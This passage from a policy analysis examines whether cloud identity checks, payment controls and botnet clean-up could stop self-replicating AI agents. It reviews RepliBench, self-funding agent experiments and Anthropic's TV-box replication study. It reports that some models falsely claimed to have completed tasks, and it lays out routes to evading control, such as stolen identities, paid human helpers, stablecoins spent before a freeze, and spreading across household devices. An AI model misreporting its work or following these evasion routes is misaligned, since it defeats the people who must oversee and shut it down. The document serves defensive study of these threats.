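Identity checks might help providers remove agents more than block them. Suppose an agent uses one identity to rent fifty servers. A provider that catches one copy can shut down all fifty at once, whereas without the identity it might have to find each copy separately. To avoid this, the agent would need a new identity for every server or every few servers, which would slow its growth.

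### What RepliBench found about identity checks

*RepliBench*, a set of tests that the UK's AI Security Institute ran on seven leading models in 2025, provides the most relevant early evidence on whether agents could pass such a check. Its 20 groups of tasks covered four abilities: obtaining a model's weights, installing a copy on another machine, obtaining money or computing power, and persistence (keeping access to the machine and staying out of human control). Where possible, the institute used simulated cloud companies and payment services.

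The models were good at using cloud providers' websites, choosing servers of the right size and handling cryptocurrency. They had trouble setting up agents that would keep running, and all of them failed a simple identity check that asked for a photograph and a matching identity document. In 2025, identity verification, which the US rule would add, was therefore much harder for models than the steps cloud customers already had to complete.

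However, the institute expected results on the identity check to improve substantially, because better image generators had come out after the test. Its overall replication scores later rose to 60% in 2025. Those scores do not measure current performance on identity checks, but it would be unwise to assume that the models of late 2026 still fail where those of 2025 did.

The institute's scoring method also matters for the design of a check. The best model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the 20 groups, and in 9 of them on the hardest versions. A model that succeeds in only 7% of attempts reaches that level, since its chance of at least one success in ten is 1 − 0.93¹⁰, or about 52%. This is a fair measure of the danger if an agent can fail nine times without consequences. A provider that recognizes rejected applicants when they return could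 prevent most of the nine extra attempts.

The scores may be too low for some tasks, because some models refused to continue when they noticed that they were in a simulation, and some claimed to have finished tasks that they had not started. The scores may also be too high as a forecast of replication, because the institute tested each ability separately. A model that can do every part might still fail to combine them on the open internet, where providers and police would be trying to stop it.

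### Stolen and borrowed identities

Some commenters told Commerce that the rule would be ineffective because skilled attackers know how to avoid identity checks. Even a provider that spots every forged document could accept an agent that uses a real person's genuine documents. That person could be a victim of identity theft, or a helper who opens the account willingly, perhaps for pay and without knowing that the customer is an AI agent. An agent that takes over an existing account avoids the initial check.

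The records would still be useful in some of these cases. Police could question a paid helper, and a victim of theft could report an account they never opened. The internet addresses that providers log might also show that one user controls several accounts. But Commerce mainly intended the records to help investigators trace hackers. A feral agent has no owner to trace, so the records would mostly help providers find and close related accounts.

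The proposal also does not provide for a customer that is not a person. It defines a beneficial owner as an individual, but a company run by a feral agent might have no individual in control. The company would have to give a false answer or fail the check. This could help defenders if providers investigate who controls a company instead of just accepting the name on the form.

### Can anyone close off legitimate rental?

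AI safety researchers disagree about how much of the computer rental market could be closed to rogue agents. One view is that agents could probably earn money through crime but would find it much harder to spend it on computing power. A growing population of agents needs more machines, which makes it easier to notice and shut down. Cloud companies also have much more to lose from a criminal investigation than from turning away a suspicious customer.

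Other researchers reply that GPUs are already spread around the world, including in gaming computers, and that many sellers ask buyers and renters for almost no identifying information. One reported recently renting three servers, each with eight high-end GPUs, without an identity check. Agents could also work through front companies or human intermediaries. If the United States and its allies tightened their rules, another country might keep looser ones to attract business. A population split into many independent groups would be especially hard to eliminate, since finding one group would not reveal the others.

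The skeptics accept that governments could keep rogue agents away from most of the world's GPUs and that the agents would struggle to compete with large companies, but they claim that some agents would survive even a serious government effort to remove them all. Tighter rental rules could push R below 1 even if some providers never joined, but only if the agents could not move to those providers.

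Identity checks are more likely to keep feral agents from running the largest models than to keep them from running at all. The weights of the largest model that Air and colleagues copied, at 119 gigabytes, fit on two GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each. A very large model could plausibly have 5 terabytes of weights, which would need at least 63 such GPUs. At Air and colleagues' prices, renting 64 would cost about $160 to $256 an hour, or roughly $3,800 to $6,100 a day. Few suppliers could provide that many to an anonymous customer, and the payments would be hard to hide. This protection will shrink as small models become more capable.

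### Cost, privacy and small users

Commerce estimated that the rule would cost the industry between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The range is wide mainly because nobody knew how many companies the rule would affect. Commerce assumed 25 providers for the low estimate and added 1,812 telecommunications resellers for the high one, though most of those resellers probably do not resell cloud services. Commerce could not put a dollar value on the benefits, so the estimate does not show whether the rule would be worth its cost.

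Industry commenters also warned that foreign customers might move to providers outside the United States, particularly if Commerce could bar whole countries. Commerce replied that the secretary would have to consider the harm to American providers before using this power. If customers did move, the rule would be a weaker defense, because a larger market without identity checks would give agents more places to rent compute.

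The privacy objection is that providers would hold names, addresses, payment details and logs of internet use for many innocent people. Commerce left out national identification numbers, partly because commenters found them too burdensome to verify, and it would allow only employees who need the records to access them. These limits help, but providers would have to keep the records for at least two years, and the proposal sets no maximum. Anyone who stole the records could use them to pass identity checks elsewhere.

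Commerce decided against exempting small providers because attackers could then use them instead. The same reasoning applies to feral agents. A small reseller could reduce its burden by adopting its supplier's identification program. Providers would also need a procedure for customers who lack the usual documents and a way for legitimate customers to challenge a failed check.

Small customers may still lose access. Commerce expects each check to take an employee 20 minutes on average, which could easily cost more than the provider earns in the first months from a customer renting a server for a few dollars a month. Some providers might stop accepting small foreign customers, and others would automate the check. Automation would keep cheap servers available to students and hobbyists, but automated comparisons of photographs and documents are also the checks that better image generators are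 most likely to defeat.

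## Self-funding agents and the payment system: denying money

An agent that gets past a cloud provider's identity check still has to pay for its server. If banks and other payment companies could recognize and block a feral agent's transactions, the agent would lose its servers when the next bill came due, whichever provider it used. This defense only works if feral agents depend on payment services that someone controls, and if those services can tell the agents' transactions from everyone else's.

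### The case for payments as a chokepoint

In *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, a September 2025 post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Denton argues that payments are a practical place to control AI agents. Denton works in the Bank's payments division, but the blog carries the personal views of staff. He points out that payments are easy to count and detect, that providers can exclude a customer, and that most money passes through a few large banks, card networks and messaging systems. Governments already rely on these institutions to enforce sanctions and laws against money laundering. He argues that enforcement doesn't have to be perfect, as long as the network is centralized enough to put real obstacles in an agent's way.

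He also likes that such controls are reversible. A regulator can grant an agent access to money, withdraw it later, and relax the rules if the fears turn out to be exaggerated. An agent with money can hire people or buy servers for copies of itself, so this access makes it more capable without any change to the model.

Denton suggests five possible rules:

- registration of wallets that agents control
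- stricter management of the software interfaces through which agents pay
- limits on the purpose, number or value of their payments
- procedures for flagging unusual payments and referring them to someone
- powers, prepared in advance, to cut agents off in a high-risk situation

A central bank could hold the emergency powers where financial stability is at stake. Consumer regulators might run the register, and industry bodies could write the interface standards. He also considers a new authority for the whole task.

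These rules suit agents that have owners, such as a shopping agent whose company has good reason to register its wallet. A feral agent has nobody to register its wallet. Its bank would see who pays whom, how much and when, but a one-person web business could produce the same records. The emergency power has the same problem, since a bank can cut off agents' accounts only if it knows which accounts belong to agents.

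### Agents that have tried to pay their own way

In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) write that an agent can support itself only if its expected income over a given period at least covers its costs for inference, outside tools, servers and storage, transaction fees, and failed attempts. They describe four levels of independence. At the first, a human pays for everything. At the second, the agent covers its costs but depends on a particular host. At the third, it starts copies on other hosts faster than anyone removes them, which amounts to an R above 1. At the fourth, it also revises its own methods as conditions change.

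Qu and colleagues found no agent at the fourth level and little evidence that agents could support themselves for long. They cite a 2025 test in which the best agents completed 2.5% of freelance projects to a professional standard. Agents have improved since then, so they could probably complete more now.

A more direct test from Japan, *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026), ran six agents on the open internet for about twelve weeks. One used an open-weight model on a local machine, and the others used models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The researchers removed a default instruction that told the agents not to pursue self-preservation or acquire resources. Each agent started with $600 and would stop when the money ran out. None earned enough to keep going, so from May 9 the researchers paid an allowance of $15 a day. On day 85, an agent called sami sold a book of its essays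 to a stranger for $5, the first income any of the agents had earned outside tasks the researchers assigned.

The agent's blog gives different figures from the paper's. In *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned*, samiopenlife reports a single paid contract, to build a bot, and running costs of $30 a day. Nobody appears to have verified these numbers. By either account, sami covered at most about 2% of its costs.

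According to the blog, two publishing platforms closed sami's accounts and a job marketplace for agents rejected all of its bids. Masumori and colleagues likewise report that phone verification, CAPTCHAs and other sign-up barriers kept the agents out, even though people created some accounts for them. Ordinary anti-spam measures therefore already deny agents some income. But the agents were also poor at finding profitable work for themselves. Anthropic saw similar weaknesses when it let a Claude model run a small shop. The model priced some goods below cost and for a time told customers to pay into an account that did not exist.

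Other reports make self-funding look more feasible, but they are weaker evidence. Qu and colleagues cite a LinkedIn post claiming that an agent published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. That is about $29 a day, within the $24 to $48 a day it costs to run a small model on rented hardware. However, the post covers only one week and reports income but not costs.

A chatbot called Truth Terminal did far better, at least in unrealized gains. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (Marino and Juels, 2026) describes how the chatbot received a wallet containing a joke cryptocurrency and promoted the coin online, and how its holdings rose above $1 million. At $48 a day, $1 million would pay for a small agent for 57 years, although selling that much of the coin would probably lower its price. Neither paper reports that the chatbot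 bought its own computing power.

In February 2026, a project called Conway announced software for self-funding agents. Its agent template, the Automaton, checks its wallet balance regularly, spends less when funds are low and stops when they reach zero. A related service would sell it servers and inference without an account or identity check. The developer claimed to have built the first AI that earns its own running costs and replicates without a human. A few days later, Christopher (2026) wrote in *Autonomy vs. Guardrails* that the service had not yet been proven at any meaningful scale. He also reported that Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, had objected that agents without meaningful human oversight are a step in the wrong direction.

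Managing money may be easier for a self-funding agent than earning it. In *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money*, Dogariu and Pouwelse (2026) built a fleet of servers that share freely licensed videos and follow fixed rules instead of using a language model. Every twelve hours, the rules determine whether each server extends its lease, starts and funds a new server, or sends its remaining Bitcoin to a richer one before its lease runs out. They ran the code against replicas of the Bitcoin network and a server marketplace. With €10,000 and no income, the fleet grew to 33 servers and ran out of money on day 153. With simulated income, it kept 40 to 80 servers running for 510 days.

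The experiment's income was simulated, so it isn't evidence that anyone would pay for the service. It suggests that a modest sum, given or stolen, could support a population for months, so defenders can't count on an unprofitable agent disappearing quickly. Dogariu and Pouwelse also let servers inherit, with small random changes, a trait that sets how much money they keep in reserve after copying. Selection favored servers that kept less and copied sooner. If agents evolved the same way, a freeze would capture less money from each, but the smaller reserves would also run out sooner.

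### Who can stop a payment

Banks hold their customers' money, so they can block a transfer, freeze an account and often reverse a payment. A card payment passes through several companies, including the bank that issued the card, the card network and the seller's payment processor, and any of them can refuse it. These companies must already verify their customers.

With cryptocurrencies, by contrast, anyone can create an address, the equivalent of an account number, by generating a pair of cryptographic keys, and whoever holds the private key can spend the coins. To stop a Bitcoin payment, a government would need to control most of the network. Marino and Juels write that blockchain accounts can never be frozen, but they also describe an exception for stablecoins, which are cryptocurrencies designed to keep a steady value, usually one dollar. The companies behind major stablecoins such as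 USDC and Tether can freeze the coins at a particular address.

Marino and Juels do not give totals for these freezes or say how long they take. Speed matters because an agent can move its coins at any hour. A freeze that takes a day may still stop someone with large savings, but it does little to an agent that spends its money on servers as soon as the money comes in. The company also has to learn which address belongs to the agent, and the agent can create another address at no cost.

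| Payment method | Who can stop a payment | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Bank transfer | Either bank | An account in a real person's name looks normal |
| Card | The issuing bank, the card network or the seller's payment processor | A stolen card works until someone notices |
| Stablecoin | The company that issues it, or an exchange that holds it | The agent may spend or exchange the coins before the freeze |
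| Bitcoin and similar coins | Nobody on the network, but an exchange or seller can refuse them | Some sellers ask no questions |
| x402 | The stablecoin's issuer, the company that settles the payment, or the seller | The agent can go to another seller |

The last method in the table, x402, is a standard for payments between programs, built by the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) explains that a program asks a website for something, such as a piece of data, and the site replies with a price and payment instructions. The program sends back a payment authorization, an intermediary called a facilitator checks and settles it, and the site delivers the data. The buyer needs no account with the seller. *AI Agents are Rewriting the Web's Rules of Engagement* (Srinivasan, 2026) reports that x402 had processed more than 75 million transactions by December 2025.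 That total does not show how many transactions came from agents, let alone from agents without an owner.

Srinivasan argues that x402 makes agents more accountable, because the buyer's wallet signs each request and so identifies the user who authorized it. This is true if a known person set up the wallet. A feral agent that created its own wallet could produce an equally valid signature, which would prove only that the same key made the earlier payments. A seller could still use that to build a record of each key and refuse those with a bad history or none.

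### Where coins become servers

An agent that holds cryptocurrency must eventually exchange it for ordinary money, goods or computing power. Denton argues that this keeps cryptocurrency within reach of regulators. Most of the economy still uses ordinary money, and the exchanges that convert cryptocurrency into it can check their customers and block suspicious transactions. He also expects a few large exchanges and stablecoin companies to dominate even networks meant to be decentralized.

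Marino and Juels agree that these exchanges can be a control point but list several ways around them. Some exchanges enforce identity rules badly or operate in countries that have none. Other services obscure where coins came from. People also increasingly spend stablecoins directly, which removes the need to convert them.

The last of these gaps matters most for a feral agent, because the agent doesn't need cash. Qu and colleagues point to companies that already sell model access for cryptocurrency, and the fleet that Dogariu and Pouwelse designed would rent servers from an existing marketplace that accepts Bitcoin. That makes the seller the point of control. A hosting company that accepts coins probably still pays for electricity and staff in ordinary money, so regulators could require it, or the exchange it uses, to check where the coins came from. This would work much like a customer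 check for computing power and would have the same gaps abroad.

Investigators can also trace Bitcoin payments more easily than cash, because anyone can look up the amount, sending address and receiving address of each payment on a public ledger. The ledger doesn't include the owners' names. When a server in Dogariu and Pouwelse's fleet starts another, it sends the new one 40% of its remaining Bitcoin. An investigator who identified one server's address could follow those payments to its parent and its offspring, and then ask the hosting companies to shut them down. This would be harder if the agents used services that hide the origin of coins or funded each copy from a separate source.

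Early self-funding agents may be easier to stop because someone wants to profit from them. Qu and colleagues expect developers to favor designs in which the copies share a wallet with their developer or pay part of their surplus into one. Freezing or emptying a wallet that all the copies rely on would affect them all at once, and police could question the developer. This advantage disappears if the developer gives each copy its own wallet and has no further involvement.

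### How much money defenders have to deny

A self-funding agent pays for new copies from its surplus, so a small loss of income can have a large effect. In a hypothetical example, each copy earns $40 a day, spends $30 on servers and inference, and needs $100 to start another copy, so its $10 daily surplus pays for a new copy every ten days. If payment companies block a quarter of its income, it only breaks even and cannot fund new copies, whereas blocking a quarter of its attempts to copy would reduce its copying rate by only a quarter. If they block half of its income, it loses $10 a day, and a copy with $100 in savings shuts down after ten days.

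This advantage is smaller against more profitable agents. A copy that earns $300 a day with the same costs can lose 90% of its income before it has to stop copying. Fraud might pay that well, and Qu and colleagues warn that an agent built for honest work could drift into crime if crime pays more. Partial controls on payments could therefore remove the honest, barely profitable agents first and leave the criminal ones.

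Qu and colleagues also suggest letting courts freeze or seize agents' assets, and perhaps requiring agents to carry insurance or post a bond. But they say nobody can disable cryptocurrency wallets at the network level, so freezing or seizing assets would work mainly on stablecoins and on coins that an exchange holds. They conclude that central controls affect how common self-funding agents are but don't prevent them from existing.

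### Know-your-agent checks

Payment systems now face a growing number of legitimate agents, and many of these systems cannot tell who is behind an agent. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) gives the example of a bank's payment agent and a corporate customer's agent settling a transfer between them. In this example, the agents' digital keys prove only that each agent may connect to the other company's systems. The rules on what each agent may agree to are on paper or in separate systems, and nothing checks the payment against them as it happens. A payment below the technical limits goes through even if nobody authorized it.

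Several companies are trying to close this gap. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes a Google protocol in which the user signs an authorization tied to the details of a purchase, and a Visa protocol that lets merchants verify agents. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) covers KYAPay, a scheme that combines a verified identity and payment information in one digital token, so an agent can sign up for a new service and pay in one step.

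Gong proposes five checks that a company should make before it lets an agent handle money. The last column of the table applies them to a feral agent, a case Gong does not discuss.

| Check | Question | What a feral agent could offer |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Who operates the agent, and which legal person stands behind it? | A false or stolen name |
| Capability | What can it do, and with which model and tools? | Possibly a true answer |
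| Authority | What may it spend, and on whose instructions? | A forged authorization |
| Provenance | Which records link this payment to an instruction, a model version and a data source? | Records it wrote itself |
| Recourse | Who can pause it, revoke its access or settle a dispute? | No one, unless it invents a contact |

Gong stresses that capability is different from authority. Denton gives an example in which a journalist's OpenAI agent spent $31 on a dozen eggs without asking him first. For feral agents, the recourse check may be the most useful because a provider can test it. Before raising a spending limit, the provider could ask the responsible person to suspend the agent, then check that the payments stop. A feral agent could pass by pausing itself, but it would need a convincing human contact every time.

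The checks are still far from a working system. The US standards agency NIST has begun work on agent identity, but *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) notes that companies increasingly issue identifiers in their own formats. Public registers don't solve the problem either. Gong cites a study that found many agent registrations on the Ethereum blockchain were placeholders with no active agent behind them.

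The more basic weakness is that an agent can avoid these checks by posing as a person. If it logs in to a bank with someone's real password, the bank treats it as a customer whose identity it verified years ago and has no reason to ask about agents. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) points out that identity checks only work on agents that present themselves, which an ungoverned agent won't do. Denton's register of wallets would have the same gap. Stricter checks on declared agents might even make it worse by giving undeclared ones more reason to pass as human.

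As with cloud accounts, a victim of identity theft may report the misuse, but someone who willingly helps an agent would not. Spending limits would restrict how many copies one identity could pay for, but running a small model on rented hardware costs as little as $720 a month, which many ordinary accounts could cover without looking unusual.

Marino and Juels propose that stablecoin companies ask for proof of human approval, such as a face or fingerprint scan in a phone app, when a transaction looks suspicious. This would stop an agent that has only a password, but not one with a paid human helper. Marino and Juels warn that agents might learn to trick people into approving payments routinely.

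### Surveillance and wrongful freezes

Banks would have to examine people's accounts to find agents that pose as people. Denton wants a two-tier system that places extra restrictions on agents and leaves people's control over their own finances unchanged. This answers the privacy objection only for agents that declare themselves. Banks already watch for fraud and money laundering, so looking for agents in the same records would intrude less on privacy than a new system would. But the new purpose could justify keeping more data, and a person who uses an agent to pay bills would leave a record of their instructions as well as their payments.

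Gong suggests that these records need not be public, as long as the company can reconstruct them and auditors can see them when necessary. Cryptographic proofs might eventually show that a payment followed the rules without revealing the rules, but Gong considers this a specialized technique that cannot replace institutional oversight.

Srinivasan warns that a handful of identity providers could become a cartel if agents need their approval to use the web, and recommends simpler registration and exemptions for small developers. A feral agent could claim such an exemption too. Low spending limits for exempt agents would reduce the damage, and many hobby projects could probably work within them.

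Wrongful freezes are a serious problem because feral agents would be rare among ordinary customers. Suppose that 100 of a million wallets belong to feral agents, and that a detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It would flag 90 agents and about 1,000 innocent customers, so about eleven in twelve freezes would be mistakes. Some of those customers could miss their rent or lose a business deal while they tried to get their money back.

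Payment companies could respond to a first warning with a short hold or a lower spending limit, and reserve a full freeze for cases with more evidence. An honest customer can answer questions during the hold, with help from a human reviewer if the automated check fails. A feral agent would have to find a person to answer or imitate one convincingly, and its server bills would still come due while it waited. Where possible, the hold should therefore cover only new payments to hosting and model companies, so that a customer flagged by mistake can still pay for rent and food.

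## Anthropic's TV-box experiment: replication without data centers

An agent that runs entirely on stolen hardware needs neither a cloud account nor a way to pay for one. Skeptics argue that models are too large to move around efficiently and would struggle to find enough computing power on their own (Geo News, *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down*, 2026). On October 12, 2026, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which studies dangerous uses of AI models, published "AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter," a set of experiments on whether many weak household devices could supply that power.

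The study concerns weight-based replicators, particularly open-weight models with at most 30 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus* lists the study's five steps of replication: the model finds a target on the network, gains the right to run code on it, transfers the weights and supporting software, starts inference there, and repeats the process from the new device. Anthropic tested parts of this sequence on real hardware, but tested the full sequence only in a simplified network.

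### A model spread over fifteen boxes

In the experiment that drew the most attention, the researchers ran Google's Gemma4-26B-A4B, which has 26 billion parameters, on off-brand Android TV boxes. These are small computers that connect a television to streaming services and cost about $55 each. According to Centrum.cz, each box had 1 to 4 gigabytes of memory, too little for the whole model. The researchers therefore split the model across 15 connected boxes.

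Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* reports that the boxes together produced 0.39 tokens a second. A token is a piece of text averaging about three-quarters of an English word, so they wrote roughly 1,000 words an hour. A real replicator would probably be slower, because the boxes in the experiment could exchange data quickly over one local network. Few homes have 15 such boxes, so a replicator would usually have to link devices in different homes over slower connections.

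### Unfamiliar hardware and inherited notes

Another experiment tested whether a small model could start inference on machines it had not been prepared for. Qwen3.5-9B, with 9 billion parameters, managed this on eight of nine types of hardware, which ranged from small Nvidia boards and Apple computers to a gaming graphics card and a Google processor designed for AI. People who write ordinary malware have to prepare a version for each kind of processor, so a model that does this work itself could reach devices nobody planned for.

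The researchers also let the model pass notes from each attempt to the next. With these notes, the same model's success rate at setting up inference rose from 45% to between 61% and 84%, according to Centrum.cz. Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI* reports that the rate reached 84% by the fifth generation.

This matters for how a feral population might evolve, because Palisade's copies all received the same prompt and had no differences to pass on. In Anthropic's test, the instructions improved while the weights stayed the same. A filter that recognizes the weights would still work on such copies, but one that recognizes their behavior might not. However, the notes helped with installation, and the experiment did not test whether copies could also learn to break into devices or avoid detection.

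### The one model that completed the sequence

To test the full sequence, Anthropic set up eight nodes on Google's cloud, each running software that imitates an Android device. An agent started on the network and had to move from node to node, transfer files and start a working model on each. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight nodes in four of five trials and seven in the other. No other open-weight model in the test completed the sequence without GLM-5.2 directing it. The smaller models could ask a larger one for help but did not make meaningful use of this.

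Two features of the test made it much easier than real replication. Every node had an open debugging port that accepted commands without a password, so the agent did not have to break in. And GLM-5.2 never copied itself. It has 744 billion parameters and takes up more than a terabyte, so it ran on a separate server and installed Llama 3.1 8B, a far smaller model, on the nodes. Switching off that server would have stopped the spread, since nothing suggests that the Llama copies could have continued it.

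The open port is realistic for some cheap boxes. Centrum.cz notes that they leave the factory with it open, which is how the Kimwolf botnet found many of its devices. Standard Android, by contrast, keeps the port closed until the owner enables it in the developer settings, and recent versions ask the owner to approve each connection. The test is therefore some evidence about the worst-protected boxes on the market and almost none about certified ones. Anthropic did not test any real-world security controls.

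### The gap between ability and hardware

Only the larger models could replicate reliably, and they did not fit on the devices. Storing a terabyte of weights in memory would take at least 250 boxes with 4 gigabytes each, or at least 13 data-center GPUs with 80 gigabytes each. Compressing the weights would reduce both numbers but usually make the model somewhat worse.

Anthropic expects small models to close this gap. It used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests into one score, to project the progress of models with up to 30 billion parameters. If these models keep improving at their historical rate, they will reach the necessary level by the end of 2026, and small replicators "may be possible soon after."

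The date is uncertain for reasons mostly unrelated to the trend. A general score does not measure replication, so a small model could match GLM-5.2 overall and still be worse at long, tedious installations. The skill level needed for replication also comes from a test with open ports. If real devices require more skill, small models will take longer to reach the necessary level.

Other evidence suggests that models of this size are closer to self-replication than Anthropic's result implies. Qwen3.6-27B copied itself in a third of Palisade's runs, excluding refusals, and had to exploit a security flaw first. Air and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which Qwen2.5-32B, just above Anthropic's size limit, succeeded in 70% of attempts when it had direct access to the target. These results are consistent with Anthropic's because the targets had hardware that could run the models. They suggest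 that the shortage of suitable hardware matters more than the forecast date, and a more capable small model would not remove that shortage.

Experts who responded in October offered judgments but no new measurements. Canal, who would have picked the summer of 2027, told Engadget that Anthropic probably has information about current research that he lacks. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, said the likelihood of such a replicator is "not zero, but nor is it guaranteed," according to Geo News.

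### How fast such a population could grow

Anthropic used the speed of the TV boxes and the number of tokens from its installation tests to estimate how long a model would take to set up inference on a new host. Qwen3.5-9B would take about 28 to 51 hours and Gemma4-26B-A4B about 71 to 150 hours. If each copy spent all its time on this and never failed, a population of the Gemma model would double every three to six days. Digital Trends gives a doubling time of about a day, which is faster than even the shortest of these estimates. The Irish Times' *Anthropic warns rogue AI agents may soon hijack your smart TV* (2026) reports that Anthropic compared the process to slime mold or fruit flies, "which replicate over days."

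Tom's Hardware calculates that infecting two million devices at 28 hours each would take about 6,300 agent-years, and treats this as a sign that the scheme is impractical, but the agents would work in parallel. A population that starts from one agent and doubles every 28 hours passes two million after 21 doublings, or three and a half weeks. This is a lower limit, because it assumes that every infected device runs an agent, that targets are unlimited and that no agents are removed. Even so, copying at this speed could produce a large population if nobody noticed it for a month.

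Splitting a model across many devices creates a more serious problem for the replicator. Suppose, as an invented example, that owners unplug or reset 2% of infected boxes each day. A model that needs all 15 of its boxes then has a 26% chance of losing at least one each day, and it lasts about 3.3 days on average. R is about 1.1 if the model makes a new copy every 71 hours, but about 0.5 if each copy takes 150 hours, in which case the population dies out without any organized defense. The replicator could keep spare boxes, but it would have to break into those as well. Defenders could also disable a model that occupies 15 boxes by cleaning one of them.

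The adaptive worm that Guan and colleagues at the University of Toronto and other institutions described in June 2026 had better hardware available. Its test network included Linux and Windows computers and household devices, and some of the machines had GPUs. The worm reached about 20 machines in a week. If it started from one machine and grew at a constant rate, it doubled about every day and a half, although growth must slow in a network that small.

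Unlike Anthropic's agents, this worm had to break into each machine itself. Outsiders cannot easily repeat the trials, because the researchers withheld some operational details to prevent misuse and, as Scientific American reports, did not name the model. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter *Import AI 467* that self-sustaining AI viruses "are here." This is true of a laboratory network with GPUs within reach, but a worm on the open internet would first have to find GPUs.

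### How little computing power the devices offer

Anthropic estimated what a replicator would gain from a fleet as large as Kimwolf, which infected more than two million devices at its peak. With 15 devices running each copy, the fleet could run about 133,000 copies of Gemma4-26B-A4B. At the speed of the TV boxes, the copies would together produce about as much output as 40 H100s, high-end GPUs common in data centers.

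At the prices that Air and colleagues give, 40 H100s rent for $100 to $160 an hour, or at most about $3,800 a day, so each of the two million infected devices contributes less than a fifth of a cent's worth of computing a day. One H100 provides as much computing power as 50,000 boxes, so a replicator would gain more by breaking into a single well-equipped server than by infecting tens of thousands of TV boxes.

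The total also overstates what the fleet could do. Each copy would produce only 0.39 tokens a second, or about 34,000 a day, and many tasks have steps that must be done in order. Many slow agents might suit work that divides easily, such as trying to scam many people out of small sums. They would be poorly suited to difficult research or to responding quickly when defenders start removing them. Two million devices can also do great harm by flooding websites with traffic, but that doesn't require a language model, as the Mirai botnet showed in 2016.

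The estimate could become outdated. TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says* notes that newer security cameras and video-conferencing equipment contain chips built to run small models. Anthropic also points out that a replicator could mix hardware and would not need a model on every device. Gaming computers are an obvious option, since Qwen3.5-9B has already set up inference on one with a high-end graphics card.

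### Two criticisms of the study

Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called the study an "interesting technical paper with more than a hint of vendor exaggeration." He said that running a small model on cheap televisions is not a security crisis.

Martin is right about the televisions. Anthropic's own estimate of 40 GPUs is strong evidence against an immediate crisis. Martin's charge of exaggeration applies more to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, than to the study. In September, Amodei had suggested that AI might hijack "the entire internet" with a persistent botnet within a year or sooner, and the experiments do not come close to supporting that. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to seek attention, since it filed to go public soon afterward. But Martin's remark addresses only the weakest of the results. The inherited notes and the spread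 across eight nodes are more relevant to whether replicators will become practical, and neither depends on running a model on a television.

Bailey, the worm researcher at Georgia Tech, told Engadget that "self-replicating" is a misnomer, because a worm installs a complete copy of itself on each machine, while Anthropic's set-up divided one model among several. He expects a real AI botnet to behave more like a dropper, malware that gets onto a device and then installs other code. Most devices would carry only a small program that takes instructions from elsewhere in the network.

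This describes the experiment correctly, but it matters less for population growth. That is because fifteen boxes that together run one model count as a single copy when calculating R, and a box with only a small program is part of that copy's equipment. Bailey's version would probably be more practical than Anthropic's, because conventional code can install itself in seconds and call a model only when something unexpected happens.

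Bailey also doubts that the adaptability is new. Mirai already ran on many kinds of devices, although people had to prepare the code for each kind of processor. AI could automate that work and change "the economics between attackers and defenders," but he does not think Anthropic demonstrated this convincingly. His doubt seems fair for the break-in, which Anthropic skipped, but less persuasive for installation, where a small model handled eight types of hardware. His claim that an AI botnet would have to retrain its models to change its behavior seems too strong. New notes changed the success rate of Anthropic's copies without retraining, and the Toronto worm generated a different attack for each machine.

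### What escapes the compute chokepoints

An agent on stolen hardware can avoid cloud providers and payment companies altogether only if it can also run the model itself. A personality self-replicator, which Anthropic calls an API-based replicator, still depends on its model provider. The table applies this distinction to the forms of agent described so far.

| Agent | Would customer checks at cloud companies stop it? | Who else could stop it? |
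|---|---|---|
| Weight-based replicator on household devices | No | Device owners, manufacturers and internet service providers |
| Weight-based replicator on stolen GPU servers | No | The servers' owners, who may notice the load |
| Personality self-replicator on stolen devices | No | The model provider, by closing accounts or revoking stolen keys |
| Botnet that takes instructions from a model on a rented server | Possibly, at the server | The company that hosts the server |
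| Self-funding agent on rented servers | Possibly | Payment companies and model providers |

The experiment's GLM-5.2 setup belongs in the fourth row. To run the model without compression outside a laboratory, an agent would need at least 13 high-end GPUs, which together cost $33 to $52 an hour, and few people could supply those without noticing. Checks on rented computing power are therefore useful even against some botnets, but they fail against the small models that Anthropic expects to become capable, because those models need so little of it.

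Securing GPU servers would probably deny a replicator more computing power than repairing an equal number of household devices, since one H100 is worth as much to it as 50,000 TV boxes. GPU servers are also scarcer and more valuable than household devices, and the companies that own them have a reason to monitor how heavily they are used. The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that Anthropic did not demonstrate replication through commercial data centers, although it expects future systems to try.

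A replicator on household devices would cause large transfers, as well as steady traffic between machines that normally have no contact. Nobody monitors most home networks, so internet service providers would have to spot these signs. Even if the transfers were encrypted, providers could see a television box uploading far more data than normal.

The agent could copy more slowly to attract less attention, which would lower its R. It could also have each new device download the weights from a public website instead of from another infected device. The website's operator might then notice thousands of cheap boxes requesting the same model, and perhaps refuse them. The agent could avoid both routes by putting models on only a few devices, but the others would depend on those few, and defenders who found them could disable many devices at once.

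## The Mirai and Kimwolf clean-ups: removing software that has already spread

If a replicator reached household devices, someone would have to remove it from machines whose owners do not know anything is wrong. Nobody has yet had to do this with AI agents, but defenders have long dealt with botnets, which are networks of compromised devices used for someone else's purposes. The best experiment on cleaning up household devices involved Mirai, which began infecting cameras, video recorders and routers in 2016. Kimwolf has infected more than two million devices since 2025, and defenders have mostly attacked the servers that control it instead of cleaning the devices.

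### The quarantine trial

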